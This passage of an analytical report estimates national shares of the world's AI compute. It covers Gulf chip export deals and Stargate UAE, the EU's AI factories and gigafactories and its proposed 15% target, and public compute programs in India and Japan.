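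Humain's allowance of about 88,000 H100-equivalents would cover the B300s and the 20 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips for its own cloud, which total roughly 59,000. The American customer's 50 megawatts would add about 110,000, which would require a separate license.

Both approvals carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the US government had not published the details by January 2026, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). Chavez expected the requirements to ban Chinese technology and staff, require records that American officials can audit, and give those officials the right to inspect the sites. The November 2026 rule on remote access also applies to Gulf data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies.

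More is known about an older agreement between Microsoft and G42. It requires G42 to check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese customers, and a joint committee reviews compliance every quarter. Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs in G42's buildings, so Stargate UAE falls outside it. G42 separately removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies.

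The Emirates also agreed to invest in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes Emirati investment in American Stargate data centers as the second half of the deal. A White House summary from May 2025 says that the Emirates will build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as their own. The chips were delayed while the two governments settled the investment terms, and Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* reports that Nvidia's chief executive complained about the wait.

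Little information about deliveries is public. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said in May 2026 that a first batch had arrived and more chips were on the way, but he gave no number, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). If the batch came entirely under G42's November approval, it contained at most 35,000 GB300-equivalents. The AMD cluster shows that Saudi Arabia has also received some advanced chips.

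### Effects of the Iran war

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its location, near an air base that American troops use.

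Reuters' sources said the Emirates would probably spread the rest of the five-gigawatt campus over several sites. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, air defenses and extra backup power. They also might put the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Work on the first gigawatt was continuing with some added protection, and G42 said the campus was progressing as planned.

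Dispersing the campus would make it less vulnerable to a single attack but less useful for very large training runs. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the project's cost or timing.

Insurance prices for these sites aren't public, but even a small war premium could change the economics. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE works out to about $3.8 billion per 100 megawatts. If war insurance cost 1% of that each year for ten years, the total would be worth about $280 million today at a 6% discount rate, or about four-fifths of the Emirates' lead over the United States in the Carnegie model.

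Electricity shortages could limit the campus even in peacetime. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Running at five gigawatts all year, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours, so each delay in building power plants would limit how many chips could run.

Investment has slowed less than might be expected after the attacks. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. By September, according to the Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah*, state-backed companies were continuing work in Abu Dhabi, and Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. But plans to raise money are weaker evidence than completed deals, and the loans Humain signed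 in November came from the Saudi state.

### The Emirates' share under each count

Suppose that the first phase of Stargate UAE opens in December with all its chips, and that Microsoft has installed everything its licenses allowed. The Emirates would then host about 279,000 H100-equivalents. If world sales keep growing by 25% a quarter, the world total will be about 50 million at the end of 2026. The Emirati shares would be:

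| Count | What counts as Emirati | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Stargate UAE and Microsoft's chips | 0.6% |
| Owner | Stargate UAE, if G42 owns the chips | 0.5% |
| Operator | Neither | about 0% |
| User | Part of Microsoft's cloud, at most | under 0.1% |

Smaller systems without public chip counts would raise these shares somewhat. Before Stargate UAE opens, Microsoft's chips amount to less than 0.1% of the world total, so the share by location depends mostly on when Stargate UAE opens. The Emirati share by owner depends on one contract, and it would fall almost to zero if Oracle turned out to own Stargate UAE's chips, as it often does in data centers it runs for OpenAI.

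Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would raise the Emirates' share of computing power by location less than its size suggests, because the world's stock is also growing. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it could reach around 125 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and Stargate UAE would hold about 1.6% of it. The 500,000-chip agreement, if it took full effect, would also widen the gap between the Emirates' shares by location and by owner, because the country would host five chips for every one that G42 received.

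### Gulf money in other countries

Gulf investors have put large sums into foreign data centers and AI companies, but little of this counts as Gulf-owned compute. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the four initial investors in the American Stargate project. In 2025, it also joined BlackRock and others in a $40 billion agreement to buy Aligned Data Centers, which has sites across the Americas. Aligned leases its buildings to companies that bring their own chips, so the purchase adds nothing to Abu Dhabi's owner share.

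Shares in AI developers don't count as ownership of computing power either. In November 2026 OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20–30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

Direct ownership is rarer. G42 paid the American chip company Cerebras for a series of supercomputers in California and Texas from 2023. These would count as Emirati by owner and American by location. Humain could become a larger example, as it plans to acquire up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States. If all 600,000 were GB300s, they would equal 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Humain has not said how many would go to each country.

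Qatar and Kuwait have so far mattered more as investors than as hosts. The Baker Institute (2026) includes both among the Gulf countries with a major role in developing AI. In December 2025 Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, through its AI company Qai, announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund has joined the investment partnership behind the Aligned purchase, and Microsoft has announced plans for a cloud region in Kuwait. Neither country has a published total in H100-equivalents.

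### The dispute over frontier compute in the Gulf

Supporters of the deals argue that American companies are using Gulf money and energy to extend their reach. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) concludes that the agreements increase the computing power available to the United States, although it takes the risks of diversion and misuse seriously. The Middle East Institute argues that American companies will gain approved sites for serving Asia and Africa, while the Gulf's growth stays tied to American technology. Chavez warns that without such deals, China could become the alternative supplier as its own chips and cloud companies improve.

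Critics argue that the deals place some of the world's most advanced computing power under governments the United States can't fully control. CNAS supports partnerships in the Gulf but wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies. It warns that undemocratic countries with plenty of capital and energy could otherwise overtake the United States in computing power. Critics also fear that China could obtain the chips or access to them, given G42's past ties to Huawei, or that a host government could withhold access to a data center in a dispute.

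The license terms allow too few chips to justify much fear of being overtaken. Even all 500,000 chips a year would equal only about 4% of the compute added worldwide in 2026, and G42's share would equal less than 1%. The first phase of Stargate UAE will have little more than a third of the compute that Amazon's New Carlisle campus had in March 2026. The fear would be more justified if later agreements raised the limits, since the planned campuses are far larger than the current approvals would fill.

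Diversion is harder to rule out. Inspections could reveal missing chips, as Nvidia's count did at Megaspeed's sites, but only after the chips were gone. Customer checks and the remote access rule address the more likely route, in which a Chinese company rents the chips where they are. How well these protections work depends on conditions that the American government has mostly kept private.

The terms protect least against a government that keeps chips it already has. After delivery, the main American threat is to stop further shipments, which would matter less to a government that urgently needed its existing chips in a crisis. At Stargate UAE, the American operators could also lock users out, but Humain's own data centers have no American operator.

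Whether the deals add to American compute depends on what limits construction. If power and capital are scarce, Gulf sites let American companies install chips that would otherwise have to wait. If chips are scarce, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for the United States. The promised matching investment doesn't settle this, because some of the money may pay for American data centers that would have been built anyway. Even if all of it paid for additional data centers, building equally in both countries would put only half of the new compute in the United States, below its current 72% share.

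## Europe and the EU's AI factories and gigafactories

Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI compute, and American companies probably own most of that 5%. The EU wants up to seven very large new data centers, which it calls AI gigafactories. If the world's AI compute keeps growing at its recent pace, the gigafactories will hold only about 1% of it when they open in 2028.

### Europe's current share

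The 5% estimate comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. Analysts had put the share at 6–7% in early 2025. The forecast measures computing power in gigawatts rather than H100-equivalents, but this makes little difference for Europe because it uses the same chips as the United States.

The forecast's own database suggests a lower share. It lists AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts and expects them to reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of the year and is growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would make 66 gigawatts by the end:

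2 ÷ 66 = 3%

The database leaves out ordinary cloud data centers that contain some AI chips. Europe 2031 expects these to matter little, but the Oxford census found AI chips in 27 cloud regions in the EU alone, so these data centers could account for much of the difference.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. In March 2026 that campus held about 2.7% of the world total of roughly 25 million H100-equivalents. If Europe has 5% of the world total, almost half of its computing power must be in smaller or undisclosed sites.

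Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share below 5%. No comparable figure exists for the United Kingdom or Norway, but each probably has less than 1%. At the end of 2025, 1% of the world's stock was about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Britain's most powerful public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 chips, and Norway's largest AI project had not yet opened.

Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have almost 21 of the world's 370 gigawatts in 2031, and names the three countries with the most. The other rows follow from those figures:

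| | Gigawatts in 2031 | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 21 | 5.6% |
| EU | about 17–19 | 4.6–5% |
| France | 7.8 | 2.1% |
| Germany | 1.9 | 0.5% |
| Norway | 1.9 | 0.5% |
| United Kingdom | 0.5–1.9 | 0.1–0.5% |

The forecast assumes that companies and governments will complete most of the projects they have announced. European projects often wait years for a grid connection, so the totals are more likely to be too high than too low.

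### How much European companies own

Nobody has published how much of this compute is European-owned. Even if all six European-run cloud regions in the Oxford census were in the EU, they would make up only 22% of the EU's cloud regions with AI chips. Synergy Research Group puts European providers' share of Europe's cloud revenue at about 15%. A June 2026 European Commission report lists five American companies as the EU's largest cloud providers, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

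These figures leave out public supercomputers and private clusters, such as those of the French AI developer Mistral. With these included, European companies and public bodies might own between a fifth and a third of the AI compute in Europe, or 1–1.7% of the world's, but this is a guess based on little evidence.

European companies also own chips outside Europe. Epoch AI estimates that a data center that the Dutch neocloud Nebius plans in New Jersey will hold about 380,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than a third of Europe's total at the end of 2025, if Europe hosted 5% of the world's AI computing power.

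### AI factories

An AI factory is a public supercomputer combined with staff, data and training that help companies use it for AI. The program is part of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. EuroHPC's early machines mainly served researchers, such as climate scientists. In 2024 the EU changed EuroHPC's rules so that it could buy machines designed for AI and open them more widely to companies.

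A country or group of countries applies to host an AI factory. It can propose a new supercomputer, an upgrade to an existing one, or services built around an existing one. The EU offered close to €1 billion for the program, and member states were to match it, according to EUbusiness.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) reports 12 supercomputers, 19 AI factories and 13 "antennas", which give users elsewhere access to an AI factory's supercomputer. Researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for computing time, and startups and small companies get free technical support. A company using the "fast lane" can get up to 50,000 chip-hours, or about 23 chips running for three months.

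The largest AI factories have around 25,000 advanced chips. JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000, each roughly as fast as an H100. The New Carlisle data center had almost 29 times as much compute as JUPITER in March 2026. Most AI factories are much smaller than JUPITER, and even 19 machines of its size would hold less than 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026.

### What a gigafactory is

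A gigafactory is a much larger data center that a group of companies builds and owns, with governments as guaranteed customers. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the largest AI factories have. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum numbers, which are 75,000 chips at each of four medium sites and 100,000 at each of three large ones:

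4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000 = 600,000 chips

Some news reports give 100,000 as the minimum for all seven, which would raise the total to 700,000.

The consortium that operates a gigafactory can include companies, investors and public bodies, and it can spread the gigafactory over several sites or countries. All sites must be in the EU, but users in other EuroHPC countries, such as Norway, can get access. The EU and member states buy computing time from the consortium. This makes part of its income certain, so it can borrow money more easily.

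A gigafactory therefore raises the EU's share by location, but its effect on the EU's share by owner depends on which companies are in the consortium. The public purchases of computing time raise Europe's share by user if European organizations use that time. The chips will mostly be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies.

### Who pays

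The headline budget is €30 billion, a figure Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated in November 2026. Up to €10 billion would come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. Only around €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future, and member states should match it. Together, these two sums are about 7% of the headline budget. The rest of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states have yet to agree on.

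Even €30 billion may be too little for 600,000 of today's best chips. Nvidia's current chips use about 1.9 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server, so 600,000 would need around 1.2 gigawatts. At $44 billion per gigawatt, Epoch AI's figure for a typical cost, that comes to $51 billion, or about €45 billion. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission estimates at least €4–5 billion per gigafactory. If the money falls short, the consortia would have to raise more, find cheaper chips or build in stages.

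### How far selection has got

The program has moved slowly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Commission announces a €20 billion plan for up to five gigafactories |
| June 2025 | 76 groups send non-binding expressions of interest |
| Early 2026 | The EU adopts the legal basis, Regulation 2026/150 |
| 30 July 2026 | EuroHPC opens the call for up to seven sites |
| 3 December 2026 | Deadline for the second of two lots |
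| 4 February 2027 | Deadline for the first lot |
| 2027 | Selection of consortia and start of construction |
| Mid-2028 or later | First operations |

The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU extended it to February for the first lot because member states needed more time to approve their budgets and submit financial commitments. So a bid needs support from at least one government as well as investors. Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

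EuroHPC will evaluate competing bids against requirements for chips, power supply, and energy and water efficiency. Haeck (2026) reports in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest hubs. Only three large sites are available, so at least two of these countries will have to accept a smaller one, share a site or go without.

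Phillips-Robins and colleagues contrast this schedule with that of OpenAI's data center at Abilene, Texas. The Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025, the month the Commission received the 76 expressions of interest, and by December it was running about 100,000 GB200s, as many chips as a large gigafactory must have. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the date for the European sites, about two and a half years after Abilene reached that size. That date now looks early, because bidding for the first lot doesn't close until February 2027 and operations should begin within 18 months of selection.

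### The gigafactories' share when they open

The world's stock could be about 125 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 at the growth assumed earlier, and about 200 million by the middle of that year. The gigafactories' share then depends mainly on which chips they buy:

| Assumption | H100-equivalents | Share of world, mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 chips like the GB300 | 1.5 million | 0.8% |
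| 600,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips | 4.4 million | 2.2% |
| Whatever €30 billion buys, at 2,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt | 1.7 million | 0.9% |

The scenario in the second row would need about 2 gigawatts and cost around €77 billion, so it is unlikely without a much larger budget. The scenario in the third row is the most realistic. If the world's stock of computing power only doubled each year, the same purchase would give a share of 1.2%.

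Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that the seven sites would more than double the EU's AI compute. This is roughly right compared with what Europe had in mid-2026, but it doesn't mean Europe's share of the world's AI compute would double. Europe would need about 10 million H100-equivalents in mid-2028 just to keep a 5% share, and the gigafactories would supply less than a fifth of that.

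A large gigafactory with 100,000 GB300s would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should have about 15 times as much by January 2028.

### Private projects

Private companies will therefore determine most of Europe's future share. The table lists some of the main projects in France, the United Kingdom, the Nordic countries and Germany. Most of the figures are the companies' own plans from 2024 and 2025, some of which have probably changed. Where the companies have not named a chip model, the conversions assume 2.5 H100-equivalents per recent Nvidia chip.

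| Project | Planned size | H100-equivalents | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, near Paris, first phase | 18,000 chips | 45,000 | French |
| Fluidstack campus, France | 1 gigawatt, about 500,000 chips | 1.3 million | Uncertain |
| Campus at Fouju, near Paris | 1.4 gigawatts | – | Emirati, French and American partners |
| Sesterce, three sites in France | 850 megawatts | 1.1 million | French |
| Nscale at Loughton, England | 23,000 chips | 58,000 | British |
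| Google at Waltham Cross, England | – | – | American |
| Nscale and Aker at Narvik, Norway | 100,000 chips | 250,000 | British and Norwegian |
| Microsoft in Sweden | 20,000 chips | up to 50,000 | American |
| Brookfield at Strängnäs, Sweden | 750 megawatts | – | Canadian |
| Nebius at Mäntsälä, Finland | up to 60,000 chips | about 60,000 | Dutch |
| Schwarz Group at Lübbenau, Germany | up to 100,000 chips | up to 250,000 | German |
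| Deutsche Telekom in Munich | 10,000 chips | up to 25,000 | German |
| Google near Frankfurt | – | – | American |

The table overstates European ownership because European companies tend to announce how many chips they will install, while American hyperscalers usually announce only how much they will spend. Google, for example, promised €5.5 billion for Germany through 2029 without giving a chip count.

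The French plans are the largest but among the least certain. Epoch AI lists the Fluidstack campus for 2028, with Mistral as a user. Its entry cites both Fluidstack's announcement and a French-Emirati investment plan, which may describe separate projects. Abu Dhabi's MGX is a partner in the Fouju campus with the French state bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia, so that site would be at least partly Gulf-owned.

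Sesterce, a startup from Marseille, says its three sites would hold 700,000 chips. Epoch AI considers that number too high for the sites' 850 megawatts and assumes 420,000. In July 2026, the company announced a building permit for a site at Alixan, in southeastern France. A permit is better evidence than a press release that a site will be built, but it doesn't guarantee the money for chips.

Some European-owned sites mainly serve American customers. Microsoft agreed to rent the chips at Loughton, so they would count as British by location and owner but American by user. OpenAI was the first announced customer at Narvik, and Microsoft later signed a $6.2 billion contract there. OpenAI cancelled its Stargate UK project, which shows the risk of relying on such customers.

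### The 15% proposal

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. The proposal is one of ten initiatives in a blueprint that the Commission is reviewing, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same target in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, describes the target as building three times what exists today while the world total keeps rising. Europe would need most of the new capacity to keep up with that rise. Tripling today's capacity by 2030 would leave it with about 2–3% of the world's compute.

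The forecast by Europe 2031 implies a world total of about 300 gigawatts in 2030, since it has growth slowing to 25% a year by 2031. Europe would then need:

300 × 15% = 45 gigawatts

That is more than 20 times the 2 gigawatts in its database for the end of 2026, and roughly 40 times the power of all seven gigafactories. At Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, building the other 43 gigawatts could cost up to $1.9 trillion. The total would be lower if much of that power went to cooling and other equipment instead of servers.

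The share of new chips that Europe would have to attract follows from the formula used earlier for the American share. If Europe starts with 5% and the world's stock grows by a factor *g*, the required share of additions is:

(15 × *g* − 5) ÷ (*g* − 1)

From the end of 2026 to 2030 the forecast gives a *g* of about 4.5, so Europe would need about 18% of all new capacity for four years in a row. Any delay makes this much harder, and Europe 2031 expects most of the extra capacity from an ambitious policy to open only in 2030 or 2031. If Europe still had 5% at the end of 2028 and the world's stock then grew by half in two years, Europe would need 35% of the additions:

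(15 × 1.5 − 5) ÷ 0.5 = 35

The United States got 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, leaving 22% for everyone else, including China. Europe could therefore reach 15% only by attracting chips that would otherwise go to the United States. In Europe 2031's scenario for reaching 15% by 2031, about nine percentage points come from the American share and 1.5 from China's. The scenario relies partly on American companies choosing to build in Europe. It also relies on Europe obtaining more chips by using its position in the chip supply chain, where the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

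The target's effect would depend on who built the new sites. If American hyperscalers built most of them, Europe could host 15% of the world's AI computing power and still own only a few percent.

### Does Europe need its own compute?

The Commission's main argument is security. The report described by ABC News warns that dependence on foreign cloud companies exposes data to other governments and could interrupt essential services. American law also applies to American hyperscalers' sites in Europe, so adding data centers there wouldn't by itself remove the danger. Von der Leyen has argued that Europe can't depend on others for the technology that runs its hospitals and power grids (The National, 2026).

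Europe 2031 also argues that holding a meaningful share of the world's compute would give Europe bargaining power, because foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut it off. This is plausible for compute that Europeans own and run, but weaker for sites that an American company can switch off. Bargaining power also would not replace chips if the supply stopped.

There is also an economic case. ECFR's *Tomorrow’s market today* calculates that a megawatt-hour of electricity costing about $95 in Europe could produce around $8,540 in chip rental at Amazon's list prices. The comparison leaves out the cost of the chips, and big customers rarely pay list prices. The Carnegie model's revenue of almost $200 million a month from 100 megawatts is only about $2,700 per megawatt-hour at full power. Most of that money goes to the chips' owner, so a country hosting an American-owned data center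 gets mainly taxes, wages and electricity sales.

The opposing view is that Europe can rent computing power and concentrate on using AI well. A hospital or carmaker needs a reliable model more than a data center, and renting lets it change suppliers and avoid buying chips that soon lose value. Much of Snabe's blueprint covers applications in fields such as health, farming and robotics. Von der Leyen wants innovations to reach hospitals, factories and farms within months. The gigafactories won't open before 2028, so faster adoption will have to rely largely on existing capacity, much of it American.

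Chips also cost more to run in the EU, where electricity can be two or three times as expensive as in the United States and China, according to the Commission's report. Electricity makes up only about 6% of an AI data center's yearly cost, so tripling its price would raise the total by about 12%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to subsidize an industry that is already profitable, and to speed up permits and grid connections first.

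Cytera (2026), in *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, takes a position between the two, supporting public help for AI compute but opposing an attempt to make Europe self-sufficient in semiconductors.

Security is the strongest reason for Europe to build AI computing capacity, but it supports a narrower goal than 15% of the world's compute. To keep hospitals, banks and ministries running in a dispute, Europe needs enough chips to run existing models, owned and operated by European companies. Its share of world compute doesn't measure whether it has them. Owning 2% of the world's compute and reserving it for essential services could protect those services better than hosting 15% under American operators. Training frontier models in Europe would take far more compute, and a program that provides 1% of the world's total, divided among seven sites, is too small to make Europe independent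 in frontier training.

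## India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

The largest public AI programs in India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had together provided about 75,000 H100-equivalents by early 2026, roughly a ninth of what Amazon's New Carlisle campus had in March. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and South Korea makes much of their memory, but neither hosts many of the finished chips.

Nobody has published an estimate of the share of world compute in India, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. The United States, China and Europe host about 87% of it, which leaves about 13% for all other countries, including Malaysia, Canada and Australia. Clusters with public chip counts in the four countries add up to less than 0.5% of the world total. American cloud companies don't disclose how many AI chips they keep in Tokyo or Mumbai, so the four countries' true share could be well above that.

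### Announced chips and the world total

The table compares the main programs and projects with the world's stock of AI computing power at the time of delivery. It uses the world totals estimated earlier and an assumed 2.5 H100-equivalents per recent Nvidia chip.

| Program or project | Chips | H100-equivalents | Delivery | World total then | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: IndiaAI Mission | over 38,000 | about 38,000 | by March 2026 | 25 million | 0.15% |
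| India: Yotta, Delhi (planned) | 95,000 | 240,000 | January 2028 (assumed) | 125 million | 0.2% |
| Japan: ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | 6,128 | January 2025 | 7 million | 0.09% |
| Japan: SoftBank's clusters | over 10,000 | 14,000 | by July 2025 | 12 million | 0.1% |
| South Korea: government purchase of 2025 | 13,136 | 28,000 | early 2026 | 25 million | 0.1% |
| South Korea: Nvidia agreement | over 260,000 | 650,000 to 1.9 million | January 2028 (assumed) | 125 million | 0.5–1.5% |
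| Taiwan: national computing center | about 1,850 | 2,100 | end of 2025 | 20 million | 0.01% |
| Taiwan: Foxconn and Nvidia | 10,000 | 25,000 | mid-2026 (planned) | 31 million | 0.08% |

The world totals include chips that weren't running yet, so the table understates a cluster's share of running compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the installation delay, that share is about 1.25 times the figure in the table.

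Late delivery has a larger effect. At the growth rate assumed earlier, a project that opens nine months late has half the share of the world's AI computing power that it would have had if it had opened on time.

### India

The IndiaAI Mission is a five-year program with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion. Companies bid to supply computing time at a low hourly price, and approved users pay a subsidised rate. The government doesn't buy most of the chips itself. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program's portal listed more than 38,000 GPUs by March 2026.

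The first round of bidding covered 18,693 of the 38,000 chips, including 12,896 H100s, 1,480 H200s and some chips from AMD, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). If each chip other than the H100s and H200s is worth between 0.4 and 1.3 H100s, the range from Intel's Gaudi 2 to AMD's MI300X, the round comes to 16,000–20,000 H100-equivalents. At the same average per chip, all 38,000 would come to 33,000–41,000. The total counts chips that suppliers have signed up to provide, so some may not be running.

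Indian companies own most of this capacity. The suppliers include Reliance's Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data center company Yotta. After three rounds of bidding, the average lowest bid was about 115 rupees per GPU-hour. Users pay about 65 rupees, or roughly 70 US cents, according to Sahdev (2026) in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*.

Demand has been weak even at that price. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Spread over all the chips, that is about ten days of work:

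9,318,000 hours ÷ 38,000 chips = 245 hours

Developers of the 20 Indian models that the program supports seem to have separate allocations. Sarvam AI, for example, was to get 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. Even with Sarvam's allocation, the total equals only about a month of the program's full capacity.

A senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government therefore plans to encourage suppliers to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. Those chips would still count as Indian by location, owner and operator, but some would count toward other countries when classified by user.

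The government also changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of their time in advance and pass it on to startups and researchers as they apply. At the average bid, this would cost:

10,000 chips × 43,800 hours × 115 rupees ≈ 50 billion rupees

That is almost half of the mission's budget. At 65 rupees an hour, fees would bring back about 28 billion rupees if users rented the chips every hour, but less than 3 billion if they rented them a tenth of the time. The new terms therefore move the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the state, which should make it easier for suppliers to find investors.

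Compute subsidies take more than 40% of the mission's budget. Sahdev argues that India should spend that money on data instead, especially data in its many languages, because computing gets cheaper without government help. The low uptake supports his view that more chips aren't the most urgent need, although startups without other funding may still depend on the subsidy to train models.

The Indian government's own machines are small. It has ordered a system for a Delhi data center that is rated at about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations per second), equal to about 560 H100s if the rating refers to 8-bit operations or 1,100 if it refers to 16-bit ones. According to *India Expands Supercomputing to Boost AI, Weather, and Scientific Research* (Mehta, 2026), India's National Supercomputing Mission has deployed 40 supercomputers, but these also serve weather forecasting and other science.

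Private plans are far larger. Europe 2031 lists three announced Indian sites, one of three gigawatts and two of one gigawatt each. The largest is probably Reliance's campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat, which press reports in January 2025 put at three gigawatts. Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said in August 2025 that work had begun. Google agreed to build a cloud region there for Reliance, so the operator may be partly American even if the land, power and buildings are Indian.

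In October 2025, Google promised $15 billion over five years for its own gigawatt-scale campus at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. Its partners are the Adani group and the telecom company Airtel. At Epoch AI's figure for typical costs, $15 billion would pay for about a third of a gigawatt. The site could be larger because Google's own chips are cheaper and its partners may pay for some of the buildings. Its users will include Google and cloud customers in India and abroad.

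Yotta plans to spend $7.5 billion on 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi, according to *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*, an article on the trade news site Compute Forecast. The two numbers are at least consistent, since they imply about $79,000 per chip, close to the $84,000 that Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt gives for Nvidia's current generation. The plan would give an Indian owner more than six times as much compute as the IndiaAI Mission has so far.

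India also wants its own AI chip, and S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at its electronics ministry, gave a target of two years, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). A domestic design would reduce dependence on Nvidia but not necessarily on Taiwan, because India has no factory that can make leading-edge chips. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, puts more weight on using AI in fields such as farming, health care and education, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. India could succeed at that while renting much of its compute from American companies.

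### Japan

Japan's main public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, opened in January 2025 near Tokyo. A national research institute, AIST, runs it for researchers and companies. Prabhakar and colleagues report that it has 6,128 H200 chips with a combined speed of 6.22 exaflops in 16-bit operations. That speed matches the chips' combined ratings almost exactly.

Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022, adds almost nothing to Japan's AI compute because it uses general-purpose processors instead of GPUs. Its successor, which the research institute RIKEN is developing with Fujitsu and Nvidia, will have GPUs but isn't due until around 2030.

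Japan's government relies on private cloud companies for most of the expansion. In 2024 the economy ministry promised up to 72.5 billion yen to five companies, most of it to the cloud provider Sakura Internet, and up to 42.1 billion yen to SoftBank, for a combined maximum of about $740 million. If the companies matched that amount, the total would pay for about 34 megawatts of data centre capacity at Epoch AI's typical cost per megawatt, or roughly 43,000 H100-equivalents with current chips. The ministry also subsidises the computing costs of selected Japanese AI developers, which creates customers for these companies.

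Japan has put much more money into making chips. By early 2025 it had approved about 1.7 trillion yen for Rapidus, about 15 times its support for the cloud companies. Rapidus is a new company that aims to mass-produce leading-edge chips in Hokkaido from 2027. If it succeeds, it will improve Japan's position in the supply chain but won't by itself add to the compute in Japan.

SoftBank had the largest publicly described Japanese-owned clusters in mid-2025, with more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and a rated speed of 13.7 exaflops. It uses them to develop Japanese language models and rents out some of the capacity. It bought part of an old Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka, for a 150-megawatt data center that it planned to open in 2026. If all 150 megawatts powered servers with current Nvidia chips, the site would hold about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the world total at the end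 of 2026, but the initial installation there will probably be much smaller. SoftBank has also started another site at Tomakomai in Hokkaido.

Both sites are far from Tokyo, where a new data center can wait more than five years for a grid connection. Europe 2031 mentions Japanese plans of several hundred megawatts, but none of a gigawatt.

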